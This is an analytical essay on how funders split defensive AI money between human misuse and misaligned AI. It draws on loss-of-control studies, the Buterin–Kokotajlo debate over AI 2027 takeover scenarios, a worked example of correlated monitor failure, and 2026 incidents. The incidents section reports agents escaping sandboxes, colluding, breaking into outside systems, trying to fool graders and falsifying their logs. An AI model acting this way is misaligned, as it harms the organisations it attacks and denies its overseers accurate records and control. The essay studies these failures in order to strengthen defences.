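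*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which a second RAND team simulated such an emergency. The team ran it four times, with participants playing senior US national security officials. The officials first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, then learned about a week later in the story that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. Participants wanted very different and often incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government needs to know who is attacking before it can choose between threatening a foreign state and shutting down computers, whereas a group of agents in DICE might be able to isolate a faulty member without knowing why it failed.

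The participants also wanted faster analysis of AI systems, secure communications with backups for critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. Many thought that current capabilities would be inadequate and that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents that had already spread so widely.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, reached a similar conclusion after examining three last resorts for RAND. One was to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. If each detonation strongly affected 100,000 square kilometers, covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 of them:

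15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150

Buildings might shield the computers from the detonations, and other countries could mistake the detonations for a nuclear attack. A global internet shutdown would disrupt essential services and probably be incomplete. Specialized AI tools that hunt the rogue AI are still speculative and could themselves escape control. Vermeer concluded that existing options are unlikely to be reliable, which makes preventing such an emergency more important.

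Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and also draws on other studies. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, which received an AI Safety Fund grant for its monitoring project, wrote *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). The playbook focuses on circumstances outside the model, such as what people use it for and where. Two studies from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, appeared in 2026. According to Gruetzemacher, one proposes a way to model the threat and the other examines gaps in how the UK government handles it.

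The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines five warning levels, from no warning signs at Level 0 to widespread incidents at Level 4. At Level 1, signs appear only in research or controlled tests, and at Level 2 they may include isolated incidents in systems that people use. AISI's July 2026 exercise doesn't clearly fit either level, because it was a controlled test in which agents reached real people and organizations.

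Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organization, gave the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, $156,770 for research and policy recommendations. That is roughly a quarter of an average Alignment Project grant. In *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response*, Founders Pledge explains the grant by saying that governments are poorly prepared to detect and respond to "misaligned AI systems".

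| Work | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues, RAND | RAND's page for the study names no funder | Recommendations |
| Smith and colleagues, RAND | RAND's own income and donors including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Founders Pledge, Longview and Jaan Tallinn | Crisis exercises |
| Vermeer, RAND | RAND's own income and the same donors, except Tallinn | Assessment of last resorts |
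| *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Apollo Research | Unclear | Planning framework |
| CLTR studies | Unclear | Threat model and policy analysis |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | Warning levels |
| CNAS project | Founders Pledge | Policy research |

None of these projects built any technology. Gruetzemacher thinks engineers could install circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty, but he doesn't know which organization could manage the larger task of finding and closing every route to an irreversible loss of control. The backup systems that RAND's participants wanted would cost far more than a policy study.

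China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). By itself, that phrase could cover an attack, an accident or a rogue AI.

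## How many programs target misaligned AI

Eight of the 18 programs in the table below name misaligned autonomous AI as a threat. Seven of those also name human misuse, and the eighth, the Alignment Project, names only misaligned AI. Another seven programs name only human misuse.

The table lists each program that funds defensive technology or research and whose documents describe its purpose in enough detail to classify it. The last column is an engineering judgment. A dash there means the program already names all three classes of threat.

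| Program | Named threat | Tested threat | Incidental cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | Human misuse | Planted and real flaws, with no attacker | AI intruders that exploit software flaws |
| Project Glasswing | Human misuse | Real flaws, with no attacker | AI intruders that exploit software flaws |
| Defender Advantage Fund | Human misuse | None described | AI intruders that exploit software flaws |
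| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Human misuse | None described | AI intruders that exploit software flaws |
| Safeguarded AI | Human misuse and, narrowly, misaligned AI | Human red team that uses AI | Errors by confined agents |
| Scaling Trust | Human misuse | Agents that red teams direct | Agents that cheat on their own initiative |
| Foresight Institute security grants | Human misuse and misaligned AI | Simulated attackers, and models told to attack | Software errors |
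| AI Safety Fund | Human misuse and misaligned AI | Differs by project | Errors in networks of agents |
| OpenAI Foundation resilience program | All three classes | Planned red team for outbreak detection | – |
| Balvi | Unspecified | None described | Airborne disease, whoever releases it |
| Coefficient Giving biosecurity grants | Human misuse and misaligned AI | Human attackers, in the suggested projects | Natural and accidental outbreaks |
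| NTI and IBBIS | Human misuse | Exercises on an imagined biological crisis | An AI that orders known dangerous DNA |
| CEPI | Unspecified | None described | Outbreaks, whoever causes them |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Human misuse | None described | Outbreaks an AI causes, if people can still trust the model |
| Systemic safety grants | Human misuse and accident | Hijacked agents and a simulated security incident, among others | Misaligned agents, if limits on their actions hold |
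| Alignment Project | Misaligned AI | Differs by project | Accidents during or after training |
| DICE | All three classes | Drift, manipulated information and possibly simulated rogue agents | – |
| AI Forge | All three classes | Differs by project | – |

Of the 18 programs, 15 name human misuse as a threat, eight name misaligned AI, four name accidents and two don't specify a threat. The counts overlap because a program can name more than one.

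The table leaves out five smaller efforts because there is little evidence about which threats they target: DARPA's TRACTOR, the Societal Resilience Fund, AISI's Challenge Fund, and calls for research from Schmidt Sciences and Blueprint Biosecurity. If none of them targets misaligned AI, including them would change the result from 8 of 18 to 8 of 23. The table also leaves out the studies of loss of control, because they produced plans and exercises but no technology.

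Three of the eight entries for misaligned AI are easy to dispute. Foresight Institute is included because of a phrase about one past project, Coefficient Giving because of a phrase in a call for proposals, and Safeguarded AI because of a proof checker that ARIA wants someone to build. Without these three, five programs remain. A reader could also keep all eight and add Scaling Trust, whose thesis briefly mentions loss of control, for a total of nine.

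Only three of the eight programs clearly meet a stricter test, which is having funded an identifiable project on misaligned AI. They are the Alignment Project; the AI Safety Fund, which funded monitors for scheming; and Foresight, which funded hacking exercises. The OpenAI Foundation writes about models that deceive people, but its one identified resilience grant is for outbreak detection. The evidence for DARPA's two entries is what it asked researchers to propose.

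The threats that programs test against are even further from misaligned AI. No row in the table lists it outright, and DICE comes closest because it may simulate rogue agents.

### Projects and money

Counting projects gives a very different answer depending on whether the Alignment Project is included. Seven other sets of funded work are public enough to count:

| Funded work | Projects | Aimed at misaligned AI |
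|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants | 20 | 0 |
| AI Safety Fund | 11 | 1 |
| Foresight Institute's examples | 4 | 1 |
| Safeguarded AI, theory | 22 | 0 |
| Safeguarded AI, cybersecurity | 8 | 0 |
| Scaling Trust, first projects | 9 | 0 |
| OpenAI Foundation, SecureBio grant | 1 | 0 |
| **Total without the Alignment Project** | **75** | **2 (3%)** |
| Alignment Project | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | **135** | **62 (46%)** |

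All 60 Alignment Project grants count as targeting misaligned AI because the funding call was for work on "misaligned AI systems", although some of the funded work would also prevent accidents.

The zeros for Safeguarded AI depend on the rule for projects that don't name a threat. ARIA lists 22 theory projects. One is called "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", which doesn't identify a threat, and most of the others are about mathematics, such as the logic of probabilistic programs. But ARIA commissioned all 22 under the program's first thesis, when the aim was to restrict AI agents. Classifying them by that aim would raise the totals to 24 of 75 and 84 of 135. ARIA's program page also lists eight cybersecurity projects, and nothing ARIA has published about them mentions an AI acting on its own.

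The money is harder to add up because the published figures mix grants, prizes, annual budgets and credits for using AI models. The 12 programs that publish a figure total roughly $1.65 billion, at about $1.33 to the pound. The Alignment Project's £27 million ($36 million) is about 2% of this. Five other programs name misaligned AI and publish a figure: Safeguarded AI, Foresight, the AI Safety Fund, the OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient Giving. Adding their entire budgets, about $369 million, raises the share to 25%.

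Most of the $1.65 billion is OpenAI's $1 billion for Daybreak, which is largely access to OpenAI's own products. Without the credits and subsidized access from OpenAI and Anthropic, the total falls to about $510 million and the two shares become 7% and 79%. The higher share is certainly too high, since it counts every respirator that Coefficient Giving pays for as a defense against misaligned AI. The lower share leaves out some work on misaligned AI, such as the AI Safety Fund's project on scheming. Better figures would require funders to publish what they spend on each threat.

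### The British sums under different rules

Three British programs have at most £90 million in total: £59 million for Safeguarded AI, £27 million for the Alignment Project and at most £4 million for the systemic safety grants. None of the grant money counts as targeting misaligned AI, so the share that does depends on how Safeguarded AI is classified and whether alignment research counts as defensive technology.

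| Part of Safeguarded AI counted as aimed at misaligned AI | Share of all £90 million | Share of £63 million, without the Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| All £59 million, by the first thesis | 96% | 94% |
| £18 million, planned for the gatekeeper's AI | 50% | 29% |
| Up to £3.5 million, if ARIA funds one proof checker | 34% | 6% |
| Nothing, by the second thesis alone | 30% | 0% |

The first thesis only partly supports the top row. It named misaligned AI, but the demonstrations Dalrymple had in mind were economic, such as running electricity grids, improving clinical trials and managing mobile phone networks. So 96% of the money was in programs that named misaligned AI, but less than 96% would have gone toward stopping it.

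The second row counts only the part of the plan most specific to controlling an AI, which ARIA has since canceled without carrying it out. The classification rules base the class on the latest documents, and the third row matches those most closely. Even that row is generous, because ARIA hasn't shown that it is funding a proof checker.

Alignment research can reasonably be left out. Bengio and colleagues treat resilience as a complement to the technical safeguards that developers build into AI systems, and the Alignment Project mostly belongs with those safeguards. But anyone asking how much money goes toward stopping misaligned AI would want it included, since preventing an AI from turning on people protects society at least as well as defending against one that does.

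The choice of programs can matter even more than the rules. In October 2026, the British government announced a much larger package. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, puts its cyber defense funding at £130 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists £70 million of this for a center that looks for vulnerabilities and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield. In total, the package assigns £415 million to four security programs.

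Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) says the funding is meant to strengthen biosecurity, cyber defenses and research, but names no attacker. If none of the £415 million is aimed at misaligned AI, adding it to the £90 million would cut the 96% to 17% and the 30% to 5%. The detailed plans for the four programs could still name misaligned AI as a threat.

AISI's Challenge Fund would make much less difference. The UK government announced £5 million for "a range of AI security threats", including failures of critical systems and misuse of AI. However that money is divided, it would change the 96% and 30% figures by less than six percentage points.

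### Limits of the totals

Many of the sums are upper limits or pledges. ARIA still describes Safeguarded AI as "backed by £59m" after canceling an area of research. The systemic safety figure assumes that all 20 projects received the maximum. The UK AI Security Institute described the Alignment Project's £27 million as "available" in February 2026, and the project's home page later described it as awarded.

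The "British" sums include some American money, because OpenAI helps fund the Alignment Project. ARIA also funds the project, but AISI's announcement doesn't give the size of ARIA's contribution. If any of that contribution came from the Safeguarded AI budget, the £90 million total counts it twice.

The 18 programs were chosen because they are well known and publish documents in English, so classified military programs and small private funds are largely missing. The count also excludes the alignment research that AI companies do on their own models. That work could easily cost more than the Alignment Project, and including it would raise the share of money aimed at misaligned AI.

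### How the count compares with outside evidence

Bengio and colleagues list several recent commitments to resilience but don't sort them by type of risk. The table leaves out two of these, OpenAI's $50 million for AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity, and Anthropic's $10 million for research on AI's economic effects. Neither is meant to defend against an adversary, so a wider count of resilience funding would probably include more work on social and economic disruption than this one does.

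Their report also has a section on loss of control, but its table of resilience measures has no row for it. This may be because the examples draw on societies' long experience with dangers that didn't involve AI, such as epidemics and computer intrusions. Societies have no experience recovering from an AI that resists control.

They also find little concrete evidence that resilience measures work against AI risks, and report that many of these measures are at an early stage or "lack systematic evaluation". The count supports this, since five of the 18 programs describe no trial and two more test software repair without an attacker.

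The nearest thing to a breakdown by risk covers only one funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that it gave around $12 million to technical alignment and oversight in 2024. It gave $30 million to biosecurity that year, so alignment received about 29% of the two combined. The comparison is rough because much biosecurity work has nothing to do with AI, and the biosecurity grants have since grown to more than $150 million in 2026. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.

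### Why funders choose misuse

Funders rarely explain why they chose one threat over another, so their reasons have to be partly inferred. The best-supported reason is that results against human attackers are easier to measure before a grant ends. Ammann calls Safeguarded AI's applications, starting with cybersecurity, "the most measurable impacts within the programme’s lifetime". She was comparing them with open-source tools and changes in expert opinion, not with work on misaligned AI, but the same reasoning applies. ARIA's cybersecurity projects last only 10 to 15 months, and a red team can show within a week whether it broke in.

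A test of whether an AI would act against its users is harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behavior in a test might not continue in real use. A funder who wants a clear result by the end of next year therefore has reason to prefer the red team.

The case for spending is also stronger when the attackers are known. In its call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA argues that a robust defense would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year, based on a European Commission estimate of what cybercrime already costs. It also cites evidence that attacks are getting easier, such as Claude Opus 4.6 finding 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Misaligned AI has no comparable record of losses. ARIA adds that the ways into a computer system over a network are "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable", so defenders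 could in theory close them all. It would be hard to say the same of everything a misaligned AI might try.

The evidence that legal mandates explain the choice is weaker. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives one example of a rule that favors a defense against misuse. The US AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers with robust screening. This rule creates demand for screening tools, but its influence on grant-makers is only an inference. The UK government says the Challenge Fund reinforces AISI's "renewed security focus", which is a policy, not a legal duty. DARPA named only human attackers in the AI Cyber Challenge but added rogue agents in DICE, which suggests that an agency's mandate leaves room for choice.

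Finally, funders may believe that misalignment is the developers' responsibility. Goemans and colleagues write that developers have become "the primary node for safety efforts" because so few organizations can afford to train the most capable models. One approach they describe for making society more resilient is to look for measures that would hinder "malicious actors". This leaves developers to deal with the model and everyone else to deal with the people who might misuse it.

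Some funders divide the work in a similar way. Scaling Trust leaves alignment to others. In *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, the British government said that AISI had so far studied how models could be "misused or cause inadvertent harm", and now wanted to look at the systems around them. In these statements, neither funder calls developers solely responsible for misalignment, so that belief remains an inference. The Alignment Project is evidence against it, at least for AISI. Transformer reported that when the project launched, AISI's Geoffrey Irving said progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development".

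Goemans and colleagues argue that developers can't do everything before release. Users can make a model more capable by giving it more computing time, better tools or restricted data, and developers can't test every combination. Future models may also keep learning while people use them. A model that was safe at release could then accidentally lose its safety training while already running in hospitals and banks.

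## Whether defenses built for human attackers also stop an AI

No one can exploit a software flaw once it is repaired, and an air filter removes a virus regardless of who released it. Several programs whose funders name only human attackers would therefore also stop some attacks by an AI.

A defense built for human attackers protects fully against an AI only if it doesn't rely on anything that is true only of people. Many do. A login check relies on the intruder starting outside the system, criminal law relies on the offender being someone who can go to prison, and a monthly patching schedule relies on attackers needing weeks to exploit a new flaw. Any of these conditions might not hold for an AI, and a capable enough AI might also get around defenses that don't rely on such conditions.

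### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has one ending in which almost everyone dies. A misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world, secretly infects most people with engineered diseases in mid-2030, and sends drones after the survivors.

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, finds this ending inconsistent because the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters, lamps and sensors in the world's buildings.

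He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate testing threefold, and stronger immune defenses in the lungs and airways by half as much again:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Someone with measles infects roughly 15 others in a population without immunity. Dividing that by 18 gives about 0.8, so the outbreak would shrink. The three factors are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works just as well when combined with the others. But Buterin's argument doesn't require the defenses to succeed completely, because he, like Snyder-Beattie, thinks a high chance of partial failure could deter an AI from attacking at all.

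He says he is more optimistic about software security than most security experts. An attacker with the only superhuman bug finder would find many flaws at first. Once such tools are public, developers can run them before releasing a program, leaving attackers little to find. He expects flaws to persist where people can't say precisely what they want a program to do, and in programs too unimportant to secure properly. He thinks neither exception applies to whether an attacker can take over the systems that keep people alive.

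Part of his evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but it deserves little weight because he took it from a survey that an AI model compiled. His better argument is that if the scenario's 100 million superintelligent copies can't produce secure code, they are probably less powerful than the scenario describes. Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries in October 2026 make his expectation more plausible, although at least some of them rule out only one kind of error.

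An AI might also persuade people that they need no defenses. Buterin proposes giving people a loyal AI that runs on their own devices, so that each person has an adviser almost as capable as the AI trying to persuade them. Equipping everyone would take too long in the scenario, so he would settle for equipping the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions.

All of this depends on three conditions:

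- Local authorities run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control them all.
- Consensus-1 can't hack every country's or city's defenses at once.
- Consensus-1 doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defense.

Buterin thinks the first could go either way, depending on what governments choose in the next few years. His arguments about software and persuasion are meant to show that the other two are achievable.

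Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that slower progress would leave more room for defense, and that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could foil any particular method of attack. But he objects that no such rival would exist, because in the scenario the leading American project has absorbed or crushed most of its competitors and nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The same AIs that are planning the attack would therefore have to build the filters and advisers.

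Kokotajlo thinks even a trustworthy rival would probably lose if it were six months behind. He would be more hopeful if several US companies stayed within three months of one another, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would by itself delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, a researcher who replied to him, considers a six-month gap less serious because building physical infrastructure takes years, which would also delay an AI planning a takeover.

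The disagreement is therefore mostly about how concentrated AI will be. Buterin himself says that defense is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. Even if he is right that others can keep up, someone still has to fund and build the defenses in time. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before those delusions became a problem.

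### Safeguards that rest on physical limits

A defense doesn't have to keep pace with an attacker's intelligence if it relies on limits that intelligence can't change. In a 2025 RAND paper, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose this approach to defending against superintelligent AI as a hypothesis to test. They look for limits in three areas: some calculations take more steps than any computer could complete, nobody can recover information that a message doesn't contain, and moving things in the physical world takes time and energy.

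In one example, Alice sends Bob a secret message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, the defenders move their keys offline, shield the equipment against stray signals, and switch to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Their last resort is a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, which Alice and Bob use only once.

A message of a single digit is enough to show how a one-time pad works. Suppose 1 means "go" and 0 means "wait". Alice and Bob have already agreed on a secret key by flipping a coin, and Alice adds the key to the message, counting 1 + 1 as 0. If AIvan intercepts a 1, there are two possibilities:

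"go" with key 0: 1 + 0 = 1

"wait" with key 1: 0 + 1 = 1

The coin made both keys equally likely, so AIvan learns nothing about the message from the intercepted digit, however intelligent it is.

An AI could still try to get the key from someone who knows it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion doesn't always work, that failed attempts may be noticed, and that a system can require several people to approve an action. Suppose an AI needs to persuade three key holders and has a 50% chance with each. If they decide independently, its chance of success is 12.5%, and there is an 87.5% chance that at least one refuses and can raise the alarm. If the same lie works on all of them or on none, the AI's chance of success is still 50%.

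People have already beaten some of these safeguards without superhuman help. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges on a network that was cut off from the internet, and spies have often obtained codes by bribing or deceiving someone. A message between two people is much easier to protect than a country. An attacker could target food, drinking water, chemical plants, connected cars or nuclear weapons, and protecting them all would take years and the support of governments that may not believe in the danger. An AI that developed new weapons from new science might not need to attack any of the protected systems.

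The two researchers want each layer of defense to make an attacker use more time, computing power or energy, and to make detection more likely. They don't promise that the defenses will hold forever. This makes their goal more achievable, but it helps only if people can use the time they gain. Unlike making one company's AI safe, the same barriers would also work against an AI that somebody else built carelessly or used for an attack. Vermeer was much more pessimistic about last-resort tools against an AI that has already spread, which is another reason to put the barriers up first.

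### Insiders, punishment and speed

An AI may start out with the access that a human attacker would have to steal, and fixing security flaws and checking logins does little against an insider. Limited access and monitoring would restrict the AI, as they restrict dishonest employees, especially if a second person had to approve risky actions and the AI couldn't change the logs of its activity.

Strict limits also make an agent less useful. An agent that must wait for approval before every payment saves little time, so a company that trusts its AI will be tempted to relax the rules. In Kokotajlo's scenario, company and government leaders trust the leading AI because they wrongly believe they have solved alignment. A funder can pay for a secure environment, but the operator decides what the agent may do inside it.

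Fear of punishment restrains many human attackers but may not restrain an AI, so defenders would have to rely on measures that make an attack unlikely to succeed, such as respirators. Legal liability of the kind Buterin proposed would give developers and users a reason to supervise their AI, but that incentive would weaken once an AI no longer depended on anyone the law could reach.

An AI can also work through the night and run many copies of itself at once. This weakens defenses that depend on someone reading an alert and deciding what to do much more than it weakens defenses already in place. A mask filters the air before anyone has detected an outbreak, and a repaired security flaw stays repaired while the staff are asleep. Automatic shutdowns, such as the circuit-breakers Gruetzemacher proposes, can partly make up for slow human responses, but defenders will probably have to rely on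 AI themselves for anything more complicated.

### Defenders that share the attacker's faults

AI systems from different companies may have similar faults. Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, pointed out in reply to Kokotajlo that even if there were hundreds of leading companies, they would train their models with similar methods and data. Monitors from different companies might therefore miss the same things.

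A simple illustration shows how much this could matter. Suppose three AI monitors check an agent's work, and each misses one attack in ten. If their mistakes are independent, 1 attack in 1,000 gets past all three:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all three fail together because of a shared fault, and that otherwise they fail independently as before:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

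About 1 attack in 20 now gets through, roughly 50 times as many. A fourth monitor with the same fault would hardly help. It would be much better to replace one of the three with something that doesn't share the fault but still misses one attack in ten, such as a human reviewer:

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.006

That is about 1 attack in 170. The 5% is an assumption, but the example shows why a funder might prefer a mediocre defense of a different kind over another good AI monitor.

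Defensive AI could also help the attacker on purpose. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, the researcher Lukas Finnveden suggested that several misaligned superintelligences would probably want to join forces, overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people instead, since one defector could expose all the others. Davidson also argued that people can offer rewards backed by law, while an AI that plans to break the law and lie its way to power is a poor partner for other AIs. Finnveden supports offering AIs such rewards but doubts people would offer enough. He also thinks that once AIs are capable enough, people couldn't tell which one was telling the truth.

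An AI could sabotage defensive work without coordinating with other AIs. Kokotajlo imagined an AI that runs impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that could stop it. Davidson proposed having human experts independently list the 50 most promising defenses, then comparing their list with the AI's. If the AI had left out an excellent idea, its developers would have some evidence against it and could train it to do better. Kokotajlo replied that people would disagree about whether the omission was suspicious, but he conceded that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted these defenses built.

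Funding from outside the AI companies could provide some of this independence, as long as people choose the projects. Buterin's deep funding would need extra checks, because AI models fill in the comparisons that human jurors don't make.

### Routes that nobody defended

Demski also objects that Buterin's argument answers particular methods of attack one at a time. A superintelligent AI would probably find a better plan than any that people thought to defend against. Kokotajlo gives an example that does not depend on an unforeseen plan. Even if France's power grid and networks could resist every hack, Consensus-1 would still have an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

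No list of defenses can fully answer this objection, because nobody can check a defense against an attack nobody has imagined. Physical limits still apply to such an attack, but they would be little help against Consensus-1 with its army.

Buterin therefore supports slowing dangerous AI progress to gain time, as well as building defenses. He had earlier proposed legal liability and an emergency reduction in computing power. His reply to *AI 2027* adds a treaty on the most advanced AI hardware, which he considers probably the least intrusive and most robust way to slow such progress. Defensive research would also help the treaty, because many technologies that secure hardware against intruders could help inspectors verify compliance.

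His main worry about a treaty is that military projects would demand an exemption. He regards military and related actors as the primary source of risk, so a treaty that left them out might make matters worse. Kokotajlo also wants international coordination. A commenter with a background in political science replied that a binding agreement is unlikely while China, the United States and three other countries can each veto UN Security Council decisions.

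The two men differ more on how to use the time. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt the wolves, because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and turn it against people. Kokotajlo agrees that armor is preferable where it is practical, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armor. He thinks the most powerful AIs at any given time must be aligned, even if weaker ones aren't. His position favors spending on alignment, while Buterin's gives more support to the kind of program most funders have chosen.

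### The 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems without permission. The agents were all more limited than the AI in these scenarios, but the break-ins provide some evidence about which defenses built for human attackers also work against AI.

| Incident | Starting position | What the agents entered | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Isolated test environments at OpenAI | Dozens of Hugging Face servers, and part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Hugging Face noticed within about four days. OpenAI's alert came after eight. |
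| Australian Medicare portal, June | An internal OpenAI agent doing research | Program files, settings and other non-public data | OpenAI recorded it within 54 days, during a review of past runs. |
| Four Claude incidents | Security tests mistakenly connected to the internet | Outside systems, including a security vendor's database | Anthropic disclosed them between July 30 and September 9. |

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, were outsiders to that company but insiders at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online.

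An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the people who led the response to a security incident on July 5 didn't see its significance. They blocked one known route, removed exposed credentials and had the affected software rebuilt. The software was back in service by July 8, and agents regained internet access by another route that day. Closing a flaw stopped the agents from using it, but they were persistent enough to find others. Eleven days later, some of them gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

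Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were still trying to pass their tests, many of which were impossible to solve as intended, and sought to learn how an automated grader worked so they could fool it.

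OpenAI judged the conduct misaligned with the tasks it had assigned. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents also knew that the attack was out of bounds, and some were willing to fail their own tasks to help the group. They expected the grader to disqualify them for cheating, but this didn't make them stop. Many instead looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators analyzed contained false entries, although all the cases they found were small tests. Such falsification could undermine any defense that relies on an agent's logs.

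On Hugging Face's side, ordinary security measures were also well suited to an attack by AI agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials, as it would have after a human attack. The automated software repair programs might have found those flaws earlier, but they would have done nothing about the user credentials that the agents found exposed on the public internet.

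The attack's speed was a serious problem. The intruders spread through several groups of servers over a weekend and left more than 17,000 recorded events, or about one every ten seconds if spread evenly over two days. Hugging Face used AI to help detect the attack and to reconstruct it in hours instead of the usual days. It has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

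Commercial AI models initially refused to help with the reconstruction because their safeguards against human misuse couldn't distinguish a company studying an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers. The safeguards against human misuse had therefore slowed the response to an AI. Switching models also kept the defenders from relying on one that had taken part in the attack, although they didn't yet know which models had.

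The outside investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze far more material than they could read, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out. People investigating AI therefore already face the risk that the model they use shares a fault with the model they are investigating. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists the independence of security controls among its lessons.

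Copies of two different models also worked together without permission during the incident, and one agent overcame its doubts after another messaged it to go ahead. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a third model, in a separate test, gained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. But some agents refused to participate, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Defenders can't assume that AI agents will always cooperate with one another, or that those that object will prevent an attack.

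Two kinds of funded defense could have helped most at OpenAI. One is a formally verified environment for agents, like the component ARIA wants someone to build, if the proof also covered the supporting software these agents escaped through. The other is monitoring. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read models' reasoning, but hadn't switched them on for these tests. It says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI made that assessment after it knew what to look for, and these agents wrote down their plans quite openly, which a more careful AI might not do.

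The Medicare incident is the clearest case for software repair. An OpenAI agent had been asked to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it broke into Medicare's statistics portal early on June 19, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent didn't need an account or password, so fixing the flaw beforehand would have kept out either a person or an AI. OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak program pays for this kind of repair, but it prioritizes organizations in the United States.

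The agent was following its research task. OpenAI reported the incident to the Australian government as a "security vulnerability" and said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The incident still counts as misaligned AI under the definitions used for the funding programs, because the agent broke into a system on its own initiative and nobody had hijacked it. A reader who thinks the agent didn't understand that it was causing harm could call the incident an accident.

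Detection was much slower than at Hugging Face. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by August 12 but didn't email the responsible agency, Services Australia, until September 10, which was 83 days after the intrusion. Agency staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that two other incidents, which OpenAI rated "critical", also took months to be discovered or disclosed.

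Services Australia depended on the AI's developer to find the intrusion and report it. That wouldn't work if an AI had escaped its developer's control and was running on someone else's computers. Outside organizations would then need their own detection, like the system that protected Hugging Face, and agencies that can't build it would need someone to fund it.

The four Claude incidents, which Anthropic judged misaligned but narrow, began with a setup error. The models' instructions described the exercises as simulations, and the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. OpenAI has reported a similar error in tests that outside organizations ran on its models.

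Better software proofs would probably have done little to prevent the original setup error, because they don't cover misconfiguration. Patching wouldn't have stopped the model that entered a vendor's database with leaked credentials. A separate control that blocked internet access could have kept the exercises contained even after the setup error.
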